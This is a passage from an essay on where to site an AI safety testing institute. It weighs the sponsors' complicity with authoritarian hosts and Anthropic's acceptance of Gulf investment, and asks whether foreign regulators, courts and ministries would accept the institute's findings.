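Responsibility depends on whether contributors act freely and know what they are contributing to. Badness is how wrong the main act is. Contribution depends on how important the help is, how directly it leads to the wrong and whether anyone can undo it. Shared purpose is how far the contributors want what the wrongdoer wants.

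Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula simplifies the argument about placement. A sponsor acts freely and can find out about the host's prisons, so its responsibility is high. It does not want critics jailed, so shared purpose is zero. Blame then depends on how bad the host's conduct is and how much the sponsor contributes to it.

Sponsors can reply that the wrong would happen without them. If so, they contribute less to it, but not necessarily nothing. In the summary's example, a back-up assassin who never fires still contributes to the murder because the first assassin might have missed.

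Suppose a safety group accepts a grant from an Emirati foundation. The Emirati state has committed serious wrongs, such as sentencing the economist Nasser bin Ghaith to ten years in prison. The grant moves money from the donor to the group, so it doesn't fund police or prisons, but the group lends the donor its good name in return. Toukan (2025), in *The Gulf’s AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, argues that Gulf governments use investment, culture and sport to signal openness and draw attention away from poor human rights records. Toukan also warns of "ethicswashing", because most of the region's AI rules are not binding.

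Toukan does not measure whether the spending works, and such spending can backfire. Winning the right to host the 2022 World Cup brought Qatar years of reporting on its treatment of migrant workers. In 2020 the government let most of them change jobs without their employer's permission, though enforcement has been patchy. A grant for testing AI models would attract far less scrutiny, so the group could not count on it to lead to similar reform. The group could limit how much it improves the donor's image by refusing naming rights and ceremonies, and by staying free to criticise the donor.

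Singapore's government commits milder wrongs, such as blocking websites and issuing correction orders, and an office there would add little to them. The office would pay rent and taxes and help the country's reputation as a trusted place for AI, but the speech laws don't depend on that money or reputation. Staff might feel uneasy about staying silent when the government blocks a website. On Lepora and Goodin's account, their silence becomes complicity only if it encourages officials to block more. The office would contribute much more to these wrongs if it built tools for finding banned speech, but its sponsors could prohibit that in its founding documents.

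The most important thing about a paper written with a Chinese state laboratory is its subject. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian security think tank ASPI, describes how the Communist Party has encouraged a market in AI censorship tools, which makes it cheaper for companies to comply with censorship rules. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) names two laboratories with ties to state surveillance, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and Zhejiang Lab. They have written about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020, and their partners include MIT, Stanford and Oxford. According to The Spectator Australia, the two laboratories have worked on recognising people by how they walk.

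Neither is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the main tester of severe risks, and the figure of 3,000 covers all joint papers, including harmless ones. A foreign scientist who improves gait recognition contributes quite directly to surveillance, while one who helps test whether models deceive their operators contributes very little. Work on refusal training is more troubling than such testing because censors can also use it.

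A placement that involves complicity may still be justified. In *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) apply Lepora and Goodin's method to fertility clinics. They explain that people who are complicit owe a justification but may have a good one. Such people might reduce their role, challenge the wrong, or openly justify taking part. An aid agency, for example, may have to supply a warlord to reach people who would otherwise starve. Lepora and Goodin accept that this can be the lesser evil, but think the agency should still admit that it is an evil.

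A hedge is harder to defend in this way than famine relief. The institute improves the host's reputation from the day it opens, but it is useful as a backup only if the home site closes, which had a 0.3 chance in the earlier example. Its sponsors would have a much stronger defense if it also did useful work while the home site was open.

### Anthropic's decision to take Gulf money

Anthropic faced a choice of this kind in 2025. It had turned down Saudi investment a year earlier, citing national security (Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). In a message leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators" (The Decoder, *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*), and added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success"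 was a difficult principle to run a business on.

Amodei's main argument was that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without capital from the Middle East, which he put at "easily $100B or more". He proposed to accept only "purely financial" investments that gave the investors no leverage. But he acknowledged that investors who might join a future round would have "some soft power" whatever the terms of their contracts.

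The investments have since become very profitable. MGX, the Emirati investment firm, co-led Anthropic's February 2026 funding round with Singapore's GIC, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX co-leads $30 billion funding round in AI startup Anthropic* (2026). Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reported that MGX then joined a $65 billion round and that Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also invested. Anthropic went public in November. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, put MGX's unrealised gain by 19 November at about $20 billion, which is 2,000 times the American safety centre's yearly budget.

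By Lepora and Goodin's factors, an investment like this is harder to defend than a grant because it makes the investor richer. MGX's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, so the gain goes to people close to the security services. But MGX also invested in OpenAI and xAI, and would probably have found another use for the money. Anthropic therefore contributes the difference between this gain and what MGX would have earned elsewhere, and nobody knows how large that difference is.

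Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of a double standard. In May 2026 the company published a paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI, but the paper didn't mention that MGX, an Emirati fund, owned part of the company. Biddle allows that the stake is probably small, and Anthropic declined to comment. The omission matters because Stanbury and colleagues expect a moral response to include openly admitting a compromise. MGX has said that its funding supports safety and interpretability research, and Toukan worries about hosts gaining this kind of benefit to their reputation.

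A safety institute would have a weaker excuse than Anthropic had for taking Gulf money, because it does not need billions to keep up with rivals and many other donors could afford $10 million a year. But if a Gulf government had to renew the grant every year, it would have the same soft power over the institute.

### Who would accept a finding

Suppose an institute in the host state reports that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. AI regulation is too new to show how an American regulator, a European court or a Chinese ministry would treat the report, so the best guide is how they treat foreign evidence in other fields.

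American regulators use foreign evidence if they can check it and it fits American conditions. In February 2022 advisers to the Food and Drug Administration voted 14 to 1 to ask for more trials of sintilimab, a cancer drug that its makers had tested only in China, and the agency then declined to approve it. In 2023 the agency approved toripalimab, another Chinese cancer drug, after its inspectors visited China. It had approved no other drug for the rare cancer that toripalimab treated, so the approval reflected medical need as well as trust in the evidence.

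European Union courts can weigh evidence from anywhere, and they judge its reliability partly by who produced it and in what circumstances. A court would usually review a regulator's decision that relied on a test result, rather than the result itself, and the developer's lawyers would ask who paid the testers and whether officials had cleared the report. China requires many products, including toys and household appliances, to pass tests at laboratories its officials have designated. A Chinese ministry would probably ask a state laboratory to repeat a foreign test, whether the report came from Singapore or London.

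The likely responses, which are guesses from these habits, differ by host:

| Institute in | US regulator | European court | Chinese ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Would probably use the finding after checking it | Would treat it much like one from a democracy | Would repeat the test, with less suspicion than if it were American |
| UAE | Might use it for American models, but would doubt a favourable report on G42's | Would want proof of independence | Would suspect American influence |
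| China | Would want an American team to get the same result | Would want the data and a second opinion | Would accept it from a state laboratory |

The content of a finding also affects who believes it. A Shanghai laboratory is more credible when it criticises a leading Chinese model than when it clears one, because it could lose official favour for the criticism.

The best precedent for wider acceptance is an OECD scheme under which governments accept one another's chemical safety tests if the laboratory followed agreed methods and passed regular inspections. Singapore has been a full member since 2010 despite lacking competitive elections. A similar scheme for AI would need agreed test methods, which are among the safest things to share. It would also need host governments to let inspectors in.

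Joint tests would help sooner. A partner that ran half of a test can vouch for the result, and its government cannot easily dismiss the finding as foreign propaganda. Singapore already tests models with Japan, Canada and South Korea, though not yet for the most severe risks.

Replication can greatly strengthen a finding even if neither team is especially trustworthy. Suppose a regulator starts with a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. The host's team would detect a real danger 80 per cent of the time, but would wrongly flag 10 per cent of safe models, perhaps because its government dislikes the developer. After one report of danger, the regulator should raise its estimate to about 47 per cent. If a second team with the same error rates agrees, the estimate rises to about 88 per cent. This holds only if the teams make their mistakes independently. A second institute under the same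 government, or one using the same faulty test, would add very little.

When test data are open, anyone can check the findings. Public benchmarks showed that Chinese models were refusing biology requests less often, and several of the developers appear to have restored the safeguard, though they had no particular reason to trust the benchmarks. But testers cannot safely publish detailed questions about biological weapons, so the most alarming results will be the hardest for outsiders to verify. The institute could instead ask a few allied governments to rerun those tests, though for a closed model this would need the developer's consent.

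None of this helps with a finding that is never published, a problem medicine has partly solved. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register in advance, which makes a missing result easier to notice. A safety institute could likewise announce which models it would test and when it would publish, so that if a ministry vetoed a report, readers would at least know one was missing.

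### A mandate from the rest of the world

Supporters of placement have a good reply to complaints about mandates, which is that the existing safety institutes do not represent most of the world either. Nine countries and the European Union founded the institutes' international network, and together they had about a seventh of the world's population. None was in Latin America or South Asia. If British testers miss an AI model's dangerous ability, it could harm people in Nigeria, who had no say in the British institute's priorities.

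Scharpf described the same problem in economic policy. When Germany's central bank set interest rates, it could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had voted for the decision. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of democratic states is normally necessary for an international body's legitimacy but not sufficient, because democratic governments answer to their own citizens and tend to disregard foreigners.

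But moving an institute to Abu Dhabi would not give Nigerians a say. Neither Nigerians nor Emiratis chose the Emirati government, and Buchanan and Keohane argue that a state without legitimacy of its own cannot give legitimacy to an international body. The complaint about rich democracies is a better argument for bringing countries like Brazil and India into joint testing than for moving the work to a monarchy.

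China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in July, claims to speak for countries that rich democracies leave out. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, collects European views of it. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, thinks Serbia's membership should be a "wake-up call" for Europe, but calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far. He argues that China uses such bodies to make state control of information seem normal. This objection is about output in Scharpf's sense, because an organisation can represent many governments and still weaken the rights of the people they govern.

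Veronika Blablová of CEIAS thinks it may be a mistake to see the organisation mainly as a rule-maker. The AI capabilities China offers attract members, and American policy has changed so often that China may look like the steadier partner. Blablová adds that the organisation could make AI safer by encouraging more rigorous testing of Chinese models, which people in many countries already use.

Caster's objection limits how far the 29 signatures count as a mandate. Russia and Belarus are members, and their governments' consent is weak evidence of what Russians and Belarusians want. But Brazil is reportedly a member too, and its voters can remove their government. Officials in some member countries may believe a warning from Shanghai or Singapore more readily than one from London. A British institute that wanted them to act on a dangerous finding would then have good reason to run the test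 jointly with Singapore, even if its own future were secure.
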